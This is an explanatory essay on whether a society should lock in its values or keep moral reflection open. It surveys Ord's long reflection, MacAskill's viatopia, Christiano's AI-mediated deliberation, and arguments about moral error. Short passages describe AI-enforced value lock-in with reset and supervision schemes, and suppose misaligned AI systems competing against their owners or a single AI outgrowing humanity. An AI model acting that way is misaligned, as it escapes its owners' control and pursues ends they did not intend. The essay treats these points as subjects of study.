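# Preserving future moral reflection versus fixing particular values

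## The choice between fixing values and leaving them open

Moral philosophers who write about the long-term future disagree over what a society should do if it gains the power to make its values permanent. It could fix the values it believes correct, so that later people cannot abandon them, or leave the question open, so that later people who understand morality better can correct its mistakes. Makers of constitutions have faced a smaller version of this choice for centuries, but the philosophers are concerned with values that might last as long as civilisation does. Much of the recent discussion responds to Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

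### A founding convention

Suppose delegates are writing the constitution of a new state. Nearly all believe that no one may own a person, and some propose making that rule unamendable, so that no later parliament or referendum could lawfully repeal it. They want the rule to hold even if a majority turns against it. Other delegates believe in the rule just as firmly but oppose making it unamendable. They doubt that the convention has correctly worked out who counts as a person, and they expect an unamendable text to preserve its authors' mistakes along with their insight.

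Some constitutions contain clauses that shield particular provisions from amendment, and their record is mixed. Germany's Basic Law forbids amending its protection of human dignity. Until 1808, Article V of the United States Constitution barred any amendment to the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves.

To *entrench* a value or rule is to make it harder to change than ordinary ones. Entrenchment comes in degrees. Requiring two-thirds of parliament to approve a rule's repeal entrenches it a little, and putting it in an unamendable constitutional clause entrenches it much more. Even then, a revolution can overthrow the constitution, or a conqueror can ignore it. *Value lock-in* goes further. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry on the term defines it as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future of Earth-originating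 life. Lock-in would be *irreversible*, meaning that no later decision, however well informed, could undo it.

The delegates who oppose the clause are acting on *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct. This differs from uncertainty about facts, because a delegate might know everything about how apes think and feel and still not know whether an ape is a person in the sense that matters for the rule.

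Ord's term *existential security* describes a condition in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. Extinction would be such a catastrophe, and lasting attachment to bad values might be one too. According to *What is lock in*, Ord's list of catastrophes includes a "desired dystopia", in which people mistakenly want the world they have. Even a small risk adds up if it stays constant. *What is existential security*, a commentary on *The Precipice*, quotes Ord's calculation that at a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90%. Some proposals, including the long reflection, make security a precondition for moral inquiry. The long reflection is a period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before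 taking irreversible steps.

### What to fix, how firmly and for how long

The convention has many options between fixing values and leaving them open. It could fix one sentence about ownership, the broader principle behind it, or a whole code of ethics. It could require a larger majority for repeal, forbid repeal outright, or try to make repeal physically impossible. It could bind the state for thirty years or forever. A proposal can therefore be close to "fix" in scope, firmness or duration and close to "leave open" in another of these, as with a ten-year ban on all amendments, which is very firm but very short.

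Definitions of lock-in differ on whether change must be nearly impossible. Ord describes a locked-in future as one whose key aspects are "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), avoid that wording because it depends on who is able to make a change, which becomes unclear once someone has created beings that do not want the change. They instead say that a feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) also supports dropping impossibility from the definition, because it counts rulers who could change their values but never will among the central cases that the word should cover.

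Finnveden and colleagues concede that the predictive definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from a thoughtful society that remains willing to change its mind but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to. That difference is almost the whole question for the convention, so the narrower sense, in which people lose the ability to change course, is more useful there.

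How long a group's position lasts need not be settled at the start either. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a group could secure its position for a few decades and use that time to secure it for longer, a process that MacAskill compares to reaching escape velocity.

The delegates may also fix either a first-order value or a procedural one. First-order values, such as "no one may own a person", concern what is good or right. Procedural values concern how people should settle such questions, for instance by a year of public debate before any amendment. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill took the American Constitutional Convention as a model of locking in not a particular outcome but a deliberative process that allows experimentation. The model is imperfect, since Article V protected the slave trade from amendment until 1808, but the distinction between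 process and outcome still holds. Finnveden and colleagues likewise think it might be good to build an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

A delegate who wants to keep morality open will therefore usually want to fix the conditions under which people can argue about it. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (2026) says that a good intermediate society would preserve a wide range of possible futures and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn its arrangements for doing so. His book uses the term "lock-in paradox" for this need to fix some things in order to keep others open. It can also be hard to separate the conditions for debate from particular moral values. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill says that, if lock-in must come, he prefers values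 that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" to narrow and unreflective ones. Open-mindedness can be both a rule for debate and an ideal of character that some people reject.

### Keeping values stable

For most of history, nobody could make values last at will. Hitler planned a thousand-year Reich, but it fell after twelve years. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims that his argument depends on: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that early plasticity tends to give way to rigidity.

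Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed account of how values could become fixed. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they argue, people could preserve a detailed set of values without loss and build institutions that pursue those values competently. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. They argue only that this is feasible, and largely set aside whether anyone will do it.

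The argument begins with storage. Writing preserves only part of what its writers thought, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology raises. A stored mind could answer such questions, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AGI that had spent a long time learning from an institution's founders how to apply their principles in hard cases. Digital error correction protects the record. If an institution keeps many copies and takes the majority reading of each part, the chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Computation can be protected in the same way with modest extra hardware and work. To hold the error rate constant over *w* operations, hardware must grow in proportion to log(*w*), so the total work rises from *w* to roughly *w* log(*w*). Copies in distant places guard against fires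 and earthquakes.

A perfect record is useless if the systems that act on it have other aims, so lock-in also requires solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that nobody has solved this problem, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. The founders might also settle for systems whose values are only close to theirs, since they would otherwise have to rely on many generations of descendants, who would also copy those values imperfectly.

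The least certain step concerns *drift*, a change in values that nobody steers and that doesn't come from good reasons. An AI system has to keep learning about the world, and learning might shift its values, as it does in humans. *AGI and Lock-in* describes several safeguards. The institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original system for each important decision, brief several copies with the evidence in different orders, and have them compare their conclusions. It could reset its working systems often and have less exposed systems supervise them. If an argument kept unsettling the copies, it could keep them away from that argument, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophical inquiry. These safeguards would block improvements that come from reflection as well as block corruption. An institution could even keep an incoherent set of values stable by making sure that nobody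 discovered the incoherence.

In MacAskill's example, a constitution's makers would align an AGI with the text and give it the power to enforce the text. They would store copies of the AGI in many places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. A convention that used an AGI this way could make its ownership rule far harder to change than any past clause, and the rule would keep the founders' understanding of "person".

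The economist Robin Hanson doubts that values would stay fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to MacAskill's book, he observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal yet often change their values, and that software "consistently rots" even though it never ages. He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning doesn't change. These points weaken any argument that infers stable values directly from immortality. They are less effective against Finnveden and colleagues, who accept that individual systems may drift but rely on resets and constant testing, which no city or firm could apply to its members. Still, nobody has built such an institution, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift.

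Values might also become fixed because the people in power stay there. MacAskill suggests that rulers might live indefinitely, in biological or digital form, and imagines Stalin filling the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. How much political change now depends on rulers dying is unclear. Finnveden and colleagues report Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also report an analysis by Anders Sandberg, according to which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

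Values could also become fixed without a dictator if people design their successors to share their preferences. Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. MacAskill argues that if moral progress works the same way, a generation that could choose its children's moral views might end that progress by entrenching the norms of its time. People able to edit their own minds could also make a belief unshakeable, out of zeal or under pressure to prove their loyalty.

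### Keeping power

Stable values govern the future only if those who hold them stay in charge. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and ask what could dislodge it. Natural disasters probably could not dislodge it. They cite Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the existential risk from natural causes this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years, which would matter little to machines running on nuclear power. Rebels would face a workforce and an army of loyal AI systems. In 2022, it already cost only about ten dollars an hour to rent computing power comparable to a human brain's. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution could eventually afford an AI watcher for every person, though it would probably need much less.

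Hanson objects that immortality does not explain how anyone would reach such dominance. Biologists long thought bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Only one scenario in the book seems remotely adequate to Hanson, and he thinks it unlikely. It comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and involves a single AI system quickly outgrowing the combined abilities of humanity. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* does not depend on that scenario, because the great powers could set up the institution by agreement. It still requires some source of dominance, though, and agreement on that scale would itself be remarkable.

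MacAskill's later essay offers a way round this difficulty by describing how an early distribution of power could persist without anyone ruling everybody. Under *defence-dominance*, holding territory is much easier than taking it. New weapons ended past defensive advantages, such as those of castles, but technology might eventually favour the defender permanently, perhaps between star systems. Each group could then keep whatever it first settled. New inventions would also stop upsetting old orders at technological maturity, when society has discovered nearly everything it can.

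Hanson adds that any power on Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so permanent lock-in is not at issue. Finnveden and his co-authors agree that aliens are most likely to end a lock-in, but they count as lock-in anything that lasts millions of years and substantially affects the value of the future, so a billion years of mistaken values would still be a serious concern.

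Hanson separates lock-in by takeover from a slower process in which competition leaves the "fittest" values most common. MacAskill's book proposes limiting that competition to give deliberation time to work. Hanson's more troubling objection is that a central power able to impose such limits could freeze values itself. He guesses that values would converge a lot faster under such a power than under competition. In the convention, the body that guards open debate would need enough power to put that debate in danger.

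### How likely lock-in is

Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storage and surviving disruption solid, but they are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stagnate. Leaving aside the possibility of aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

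They also give a statistical reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If a society has a fixed chance *p* each year of entering a state it cannot leave, its chance of avoiding that state for *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of avoiding lock-in for ten thousand years is about 1 in 22,000. A society that kept lowering *p* could escape this result, much as Ord hopes to escape accumulating catastrophe, but it would already have stabilised something important about itself.

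History offers some evidence about whether people would use the power to fix values, and MacAskill finds it discouraging. Between 1209 and 1229 Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to a book on AI risk, Hanson (2025) doubts that all influence must come early and then vanish. He suggests that people might instead have a long period in which to respond to what their successors do and reward some behaviours over others. These are informed guesses, since nobody has observed a lock-in, but a mistake could last so long that the choice matters in practice even if the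 probability of lock-in is modest.

### Moral realism and anti-realism

The choice matters whether or not there are correct values to find. *Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Anti-realists* deny this, and hold that moral claims merely express attitudes, depend on attitudes for their truth, or are all false. A realist delegate can oppose the unamendable clause because the convention may have missed the truth, or support it because the convention has found the truth and later people may lose it. An anti-realist can also take either side. She may oppose the clause because it could cut her society off from her *idealised values*, which are those she would hold after more thought and with better information. Or she may support it because she cares about her current values and sees no reason to let strangers replace them. Realism does affect how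 many different futures are possible. Finnveden and colleagues allow that, if some form of realism is true, institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously might converge on very similar behaviour from very different starting points. Only institutions that refused some inquiries could then keep rival values indefinitely, so a realist who expects convergence has particular reason to fear a clause that ends moral inquiry.

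## Proposals for a period of reflection

Several philosophers have proposed that humanity postpone irreversible decisions until it has thought much harder about what is valuable. They disagree about what to postpone, who should do the thinking, how long it should take and how anyone would know it was finished. The best-known proposal is the long reflection, which William MacAskill described in interviews in 2018 and Toby Ord developed in *The Precipice*. Later proposals drop parts of it. Some would let societies keep experimenting or competing while people deliberate, and one of the most recent would have AI do much of the thinking.

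### Ord's three stages

Ord proposes a strategy for humanity in three phases, which *What is existential security* quotes as reaching existential security, the long reflection and achieving our potential. Humanity would first escape immediate dangers and build lasting safeguards against new ones. It would then work out what kind of future would be best before starting to create it.

Ord gets this order by imagining humanity as a single agent that plans ahead. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), an interview, he says such an agent would first make itself safe, then decide how to use its resources, then use them. He expects real people to fight over how closely they follow the plan. He still puts safety first because only people alive now can get humanity through its present dangers, while later generations can decide what an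 ideal world would be.

The long reflection also addresses a failure that Ord does not count as an existential catastrophe. Humanity might survive with its options open but never choose well, following a bad path for millions of years even though it could have turned back at any time. Robert Wiblin told him that this seemed almost as likely as a catastrophe.

Ord's "long reflection" would delay only bold steps that could lock in much of the future, such as settling other galaxies. He wants humanity to be confident about the broad shape of its aims before taking each one. In passages that MichaelA collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he adds that life and progress in most areas would continue. His model is the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries across many fields while people got on with everything else.

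Ord considers minimising lock-in as a general rule for the period. But following it might require permanently ruling out options that would destroy all the others, such as deliberate extinction. Because people might later find good reason to choose extinction, though this is unlikely, Ord would rather delay their ability to choose it or require a large supermajority. Similarly, he suggests making the commitment to avoiding catastrophe very difficult to overturn without strictly locking it in.

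In a 2020 interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord said that many people might have projects other than reflection, but that anyone who wished could join a public conversation about how to govern a growing number of planets and whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common. Participants would also have to decide whether they wanted one unified future or many different ones, and whether separate civilisations would need a constitution to stop them from destroying each other.

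Ord says the period should last as long as necessary, which he guesses will be centuries or more. Its ultimate aim is a final answer to which future is best, but humanity could move on before reaching one. He asks for a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept, rather than a truce that reflects who holds power. If ethics turns out to depend on what people like, he expects some disagreements to be permanent and would accept the best achievable compromise. A review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds that, on Ord's account, humanity could at least work out how much certainty or consensus is enough. The people reflecting would therefore have to decide during the period what would justify ending it.

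Arden Koehler, who interviewed Ord with Wiblin, asked whether this would end up looking like ordinary politics. Ord agreed that current political debate falls far short of what he has in mind. He was somewhat reassured that philosophers and other writers already discuss ideal futures without fierce fights, and he hoped this would last for a while. But he said fighting might start once people realised they could put the answers into practice. His plan leaves the main discussion until humanity is safe and powerful, which is when people would have most reason to fight over it.

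The first two stages also overlap somewhat. Ord writes of everything after existential security that "The rest can wait," but the *Notre Dame* review replies that people need some philosophy to reach security. They have to decide how to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, whether a tiny probability of an enormous gain should outweigh a modest but certain benefit, and which catastrophes matter most. Some philosophers hold that it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. On that view, a permanent dystopia would be terrible but a peaceful extinction might not be, so people should concentrate on preventing dystopia.

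Ord partly concedes this in the book, granting that some ethical questions may be more urgent than security and that people should explore those questions while working on security. According to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Long reflection*, Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson go further and object that humanity could hardly make itself secure without taking many of the irreversible decisions it was meant to postpone.

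### MacAskill's early versions

MacAskill's 2018 statements are more sweeping than Ord's. In an interview with Wiblin, which MichaelA excerpts, he imagined a world that had cut extinction risk to almost zero and had far more intelligence and technology than ours. Perhaps ten billion people would then spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable. Meanwhile, they would not settle the stars or commit civilisation to any one plan.

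He defended the length by comparing it with the time a person should spend thinking before choosing a career. Ten thousand years is one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future, and the same share of an 80,000-hour working life is 48 minutes.

It is unclear how literally to take the ten billion. MichaelA doubts MacAskill wants everyone to become a philosopher and suggests the figure might include people who help indirectly by keeping the economy running. He also thinks the work should take less than 10,000 years.

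MacAskill wants the participants to begin with as little fixed as possible, leaving open even how they judge moral claims. They would commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, better knowledge of the facts, more empathy and more time. He hopes they would eventually find a goal that people with very different values could support. If they couldn't, they might agree to let part of civilisation pursue art and human flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss.

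Later that year, on the AI Alignment Podcast, MacAskill raised the possible length to a million years. He also considered a case in which people had built obedient AI systems that ran the economy, and could tell them to work out what is right and then do it. MacAskill is sympathetic to moral realism, but he thought this would be "quite a reckless thing to do" because it would close off so many options. He would instead have the systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new experiences that taught people something about morality. Humans would keep the final judgement, or hand it over gradually, perhaps very slowly.

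MacAskill also considered a much simpler scheme in which ten billion people would divide the universe equally, with perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and then trade. He expected a pretty good outcome, but worried that if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might never find it. He hoped that a long shared inquiry would lead well-informed people to converge on that view. If they did not converge, he would begin to doubt that a correct view existed. The reflection could therefore provide much better evidence about moral realism than any present-day survey of opinion.

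Other estimates of the length vary just as widely. The wiki entry lists Ord's "centuries (or more)", "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from the Global Priorities Institute's 2019 research agenda, and "thousands or millions of years" from the writer Wei Dai. Ord calls his figure a guess, and MacAskill chose his by comparison with how long civilisation might last. Neither based his figure on an estimate of how fast moral inquiry would progress, so the figures indicate how long they would be willing to wait but are little guide to how long the work would take.

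### A morally exploratory world

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill still recommends a long reflection, which he describes as a stable and safe period for debating the nature of the good life. But he puts more weight on practical experiment. In what he calls a *morally exploratory world*, societies would try out different ways of living, and people could move from one society to another.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a 2022 critique by the forum writer Larks, quotes the main passages. MacAskill wants more cultural and intellectual diversity, and to arrange things so that cultural evolution leads towards morally better societies. He thinks fairly free migration would help, because when people leave one society for another, that is some evidence that the second is better for them. He does not think a high birth rate or fast economic growth shows that a society is morally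 superior, although either could help it outcompete its neighbours.

In such a world, MacAskill would discourage lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, especially by people in political office. He would also stop any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, possibly through international limits on the size of a country's population. He would have humanity live this way for many centuries before spreading to the stars. A writer in *Prospect* who broadly agrees with him recommends focusing on "meta-values", broad principles and dispositions that help a society improve morally, instead of committing entirely to one political, sexual or religious morality.

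A precursor of the idea is the "meta-utopia" in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which many communities pursue their own visions of the ideal society. Anyone may leave a community, and no community may impose its vision on another. The blogger Scott Alexander later proposed a similar arrangement called Archipelago. MacAskill notes the resemblance in a 2026 essay and says the core idea of his own account is that individual free choice would lead the best societies to win out over time. On this account, migration is part of the moral inquiry, so even people who never read philosophy would take part whenever they decided where to live.

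Larks argues that the rules would interfere with this process. If a country reached its population limit, it would have to turn migrants away, and migration would no longer show where people most wanted to live. MacAskill compares the limit to antitrust law, but Larks points out that antitrust law forbids certain unfair ways of becoming a monopoly, not being one. A closer parallel would bar countries from growing by means such as slavery but let them grow without limit through immigration or births. That version would preserve the evidence from migration, but it would also let one very attractive culture grow large enough to dominate the others, which is what MacAskill wanted to prevent.

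Migration can mislead even without a limit. Larks imagines a society that is slightly happier than its neighbour because its members have no children. It stays populated only through immigration from the neighbour, which has a high birth rate. A count of migrants would rank the childless society higher, although it could not exist without the other one. MacAskill claims only that migration gives "some evidence", so he can accept the example, but somebody would then have to interpret the figures. More broadly, Larks worries that people who no longer have to compete would lose touch with reality.

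### Competing through AI while people deliberate

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in 2021 that people could protect their deliberation without a full pause. He uses *deliberation* to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world and from one another, and resolving disagreements. He worries that *competition*, which includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars, changes the people who engage in it. It pressures them to adopt the ideas that spread best, and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, whether or not they trust its judgement.

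Christiano gives the example of two rivals, Alice and Bob, who have not yet worked out what they want. To stop competing until they have, they would need to give up fighting and any economic development that might later put one of them ahead, which Christiano calls a tall order. He proposes that they separate competition from deliberation. Each has an AI system that competes for them by earning money, fighting if necessary and keeping its owner safe, while Alice and Bob deliberate at a human pace. Once they have a clearer idea of what they want, they tell their systems how to use the influence the systems have built up.

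This works only if the AI systems reliably pursue their owners' goals and can shield their owners from outside competition. If alignment fails, Alice's best way to compete with Bob may be to empower systems that will end up competing with her too.

Christiano imagines people living recognisable lives, raising new generations and changing themselves slowly and carefully. He mentioned a period of ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but admitted that even this might not be realistic. Different people could reach their conclusions at different times, so nobody would have to declare the process over for everyone. He expects people to hand over responsibility to AI systems eventually, but only once those systems no longer seem crazy to them.

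Christiano acknowledges gaps in his plan. Alice and Bob must talk to learn from each other, but each conversation is also an opportunity to manipulate. If they deliberated separately, neither would learn from the other, and one of them might turn hostile before they met again. Their AI systems also keep competing at full speed while they talk, so it may become obvious which of them has won before they reach any agreement. Each would have gained from a promise of mutual respect made while neither knew who would end up with the power, but once the winner was obvious, it would be too late. Christiano suggests that they might quickly agree to stay ignorant of the results until they have settled on better terms.

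Christiano is also uneasy about how much his plan would protect people who reason badly. At present, a community with hopeless habits of thought tends to lose ground to others, but under the plan it could keep its resources indefinitely and spend them on something nobody really likes. He suggests keeping some harmless forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live. In this respect, his plan resembles MacAskill's exploratory world.

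### Viatopia

In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a more general concept, *viatopia*, in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. A viatopia is a transitional stage in which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. The name means "by way of this place". MacAskill compares viatopia to a teenager's education, which is worth having before the teenager knows what to do in life, and to high ground, where lost travellers can survey the terrain before choosing a direction. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia could be, but he now thinks there may be others.

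The essay's notes give a more exact definition. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. In symbols, where *E*(*S*) is the expected value of society *S* and *B* is the value of a best feasible outcome, the condition is

*E*(*S*) ≥ 0.5 × *B*.

A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, based on the probabilities a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign today.

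Suppose the best feasible outcome scores 100 and a worthless future scores 0. A society with a 60% chance of reaching 90 and a 40% chance of ending at 0 has an expected value of 54, so it meets the threshold. If the bad outcome were instead a dystopia scoring −20, the expected value would fall to 46, and the society would miss the threshold despite its good chance of an excellent future.

For moral theories that don't measure value on a scale like this, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. He also counts the whole history of a society as part of the outcome, which allows for the view that no future could be near-best if a dictator, even a benevolent one, had seized power to bring it about.

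The definition concerns where a society is heading and does not mention reflection. If a well-informed observer were confident that a society had found the correct values, that society could fix them in place and still meet the threshold, at least while it still counted as an intermediate stage. MacAskill's case for openness rests on the separate claim that people today cannot identify the ideal society with such confidence.

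He uses that claim against *utopianism*, the approach of designing an ideal end state and aiming for it. From Plato's *Republic* onwards, writers have described supposed utopias that look dystopian to later readers, and he expects ours will too. The opposite approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time without any larger plan. Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it "protopianism". MacAskill sees much merit in it, but doubts that it would be enough during a transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. Many huge problems would arrive at once, and people would have to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Someone who only tackles the next problem has no way to make that choice, and may choose short-term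 gains that make the long term worse.

MacAskill adapts an idea from John Rawls to say what a viatopia would contain. Rawls's *primary goods* are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. *Societal primary goods* would be things that benefit a society whatever future its members are aiming for. MacAskill's list includes material abundance, scientific and technological ability, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to gain from trade and to coordinate to avoid war. One could dispute whether these goods are neutral between moral views.

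These goods would make a society capable but not wise, so MacAskill adds conditions that would help it choose its direction. People should be able and motivated to reflect on their values. Collective debate should let better arguments win over time, and decision-making should help people get what they value. He calls the list provisional. It leaves open who would take part in the debate and which decisions would have to wait, so two societies could both aim at viatopia and make very different rules about settling space.

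MacAskill also drops the requirement that reflection last a fixed, long time. Superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflective process "might not need to last very long in calendar time", and he considers it unwise to build a long period into the definition. He doesn't say when a viatopia should end. One reader of the essay suggested that it never should, and that a society might do best to treat every answer about how to live as provisional, even aeons from now. That would protect people from settling on a mistake, but it would not fit Ord's proposal, whose third stage consists of acting on a conclusion.

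### Deep reflection

*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, takes the idea of a short period further. According to the essay, Ord has explained that he did not mean the long reflection as an exact proposal, and people could not realistically freeze progress for 1,000 years to reflect. But they could still do something similar before transforming the universe on a large scale. Drawing on earlier work at Forethought, the essay suggests that once AI can automate thinking, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might produce much more progress than 1,000 years of human reflection. That would require moral inquiry to run a few hundred times faster than it does now.

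In a deep reflection, humanity would postpone major transformations of the universe instead of leaving them to the unplanned decisions of private actors. It would then use AI-assisted planning to look for good options that people would probably miss, because those options might be strange and have no natural supporters. One example is creating digital minds that can experience extraordinary joy but are nothing like human minds. The essay does not say who would declare the reflection finished or by what test.

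How much time this saves depends on who makes the final judgement. In 2018 MacAskill wanted AI to supply arguments and humans to decide. That might still save centuries of research, but people would need time to read the arguments, discuss them and change their minds, which could take far longer than a few years. *For A Deep Reflection* largely avoids this delay by treating superintelligence as a better decision-maker that is worth waiting for. A society that adopted this approach would finish reflecting sooner, but it would come closer to the arrangement MacAskill called reckless.

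### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What waits | Who reflects | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's long reflection (2020) | Bold steps that may be irreversible | Anyone who joins a public conversation | Centuries or more | Enough confidence in the broad aim, or the best available compromise |
| MacAskill's early versions (2018) | Settling the stars and committing to one plan | Perhaps ten billion people, with AI as adviser | 10,000 to a million years | A shared goal or a compromise |
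| Morally exploratory world (2022) | Spreading to the stars | Many societies, through debate, experiment and migration | Many centuries | No set test; the best societies should win out |
| Christiano's separation of deliberation from competition (2021) | No general pause; AI systems compete for people | Individuals and communities, at a human pace | Perhaps ten years to a generation | People decide what they want, at different times |
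| Viatopia (2026) | Choices that would close off good futures | Society at large, in a form still to be chosen | No fixed length | No set test |
| Deep reflection (2026) | Transforming the universe on a large scale | AI systems, to a large extent | A few years | No set test |

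## The argument from moral error for keeping options open

The main case for these proposals starts from the history of moral mistakes. Past societies were confident in values that now look terrible, and ours is probably no exception. An irreversible choice would make our mistakes permanent. Later people could learn more about morality than we know and would act on what they learned, so it would be better to wait.

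At the founding convention, the delegates who oppose the unamendable clause want to protect *moral option value*, the expected gain from being able to act later on better moral knowledge. The writer Wei Dai uses a broader term, "normative option value", because he is concerned with uncertainty about rational choice as well as about values. He means the ability to do the best thing eventually, with as many resources as possible. He considers preserving this ability the most important task for now, because he thinks careful philosophy has so far mostly shown how far we are from understanding either subject.

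### The record of moral error

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that our society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale and the responsibility of many people. American slavery qualifies partly because people who owned no slaves bought what slaves produced.

One of Williams's arguments is inductive. Nearly every society we know of has oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, fought needless wars or routinely tortured prisoners, and he suspects that many of those responsible believed they were doing right. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. They recognized their progress without seeing the wrongs they still had to correct, and Williams thinks we are in the same position.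 His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. That would be remarkable luck, since the first generation to get everything right would more likely have parents who got nearly everything right.

This induction uses our values to show that earlier ones were wrong. As Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out, people absorb the values of their own time, so history will trivially seem to them to have moved towards those values. Even if this means that our judgement of the past is weak evidence of error, societies have also disagreed with one another about slavery, religion and punishment. If these questions have correct answers, most societies have been wrong about something, whichever of them was right. And someone who distrusts today's values too much to condemn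 the past has even less reason to make those values permanent.

In his other argument, which does not depend on history, Williams asks readers to imagine a society organised exactly as they think best. It could still be badly wrong about who has moral standing, what counts as a just punishment, how much the rich owe the poor or what anyone owes to future generations. Many of these errors can go in either direction. For example, a society can punish too harshly or too leniently. Suppose we are 95% confident in each of fifteen such judgements, and that they are independent. The chance that all fifteen are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Williams thinks this figure is too high, because a full list would be much longer and would include judgements that deserve less than 95% confidence.

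The figure depends on the judgements being independent. People often hold moral views as a package, and if the fifteen were either all right or all wrong, the chance that all were right would be 95%. The true chance is presumably somewhere in between, though Williams notes that some of the possible errors exclude each other, which makes it more likely that we are making at least one.

Both arguments are much stronger against fixing a whole moral code than against fixing one rule. The Romans were wrong about a great deal, but they were right to give up human sacrifice. A delegate can believe that the convention has probably made a serious mistake somewhere and still be nearly certain that it is right about slavery. On Williams's numbers, entrenching one judgement carries a 5% risk of error, and entrenching all fifteen carries a 54% risk of at least one error.

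Williams writes for moral realists, but anti-realists can use a similar argument. *For A Deep Reflection* compares morality with beauty. Someone who denies that beauty is objective can still think careful planning would produce a more beautiful universe than haste would.

### How a mistake becomes permanent

In 1861, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment in the hope of stopping Southern states from seceding. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject, but too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong, and a disastrous war was better than locking the country into a policy it might later find abhorrent.

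Williams makes a milder complaint about Prohibition. The Eighteenth Amendment banned alcohol directly instead of giving Congress the power to ban it. Later legislators who had seen the results therefore needed a supermajority to undo a decision made before those results were known. He prefers sunset clauses, which end a policy unless people who have lived under it choose to keep it. A society can also lose flexibility without any law. People can get around many American towns only by driving, so giving up private cars would require rebuilding those towns almost completely.

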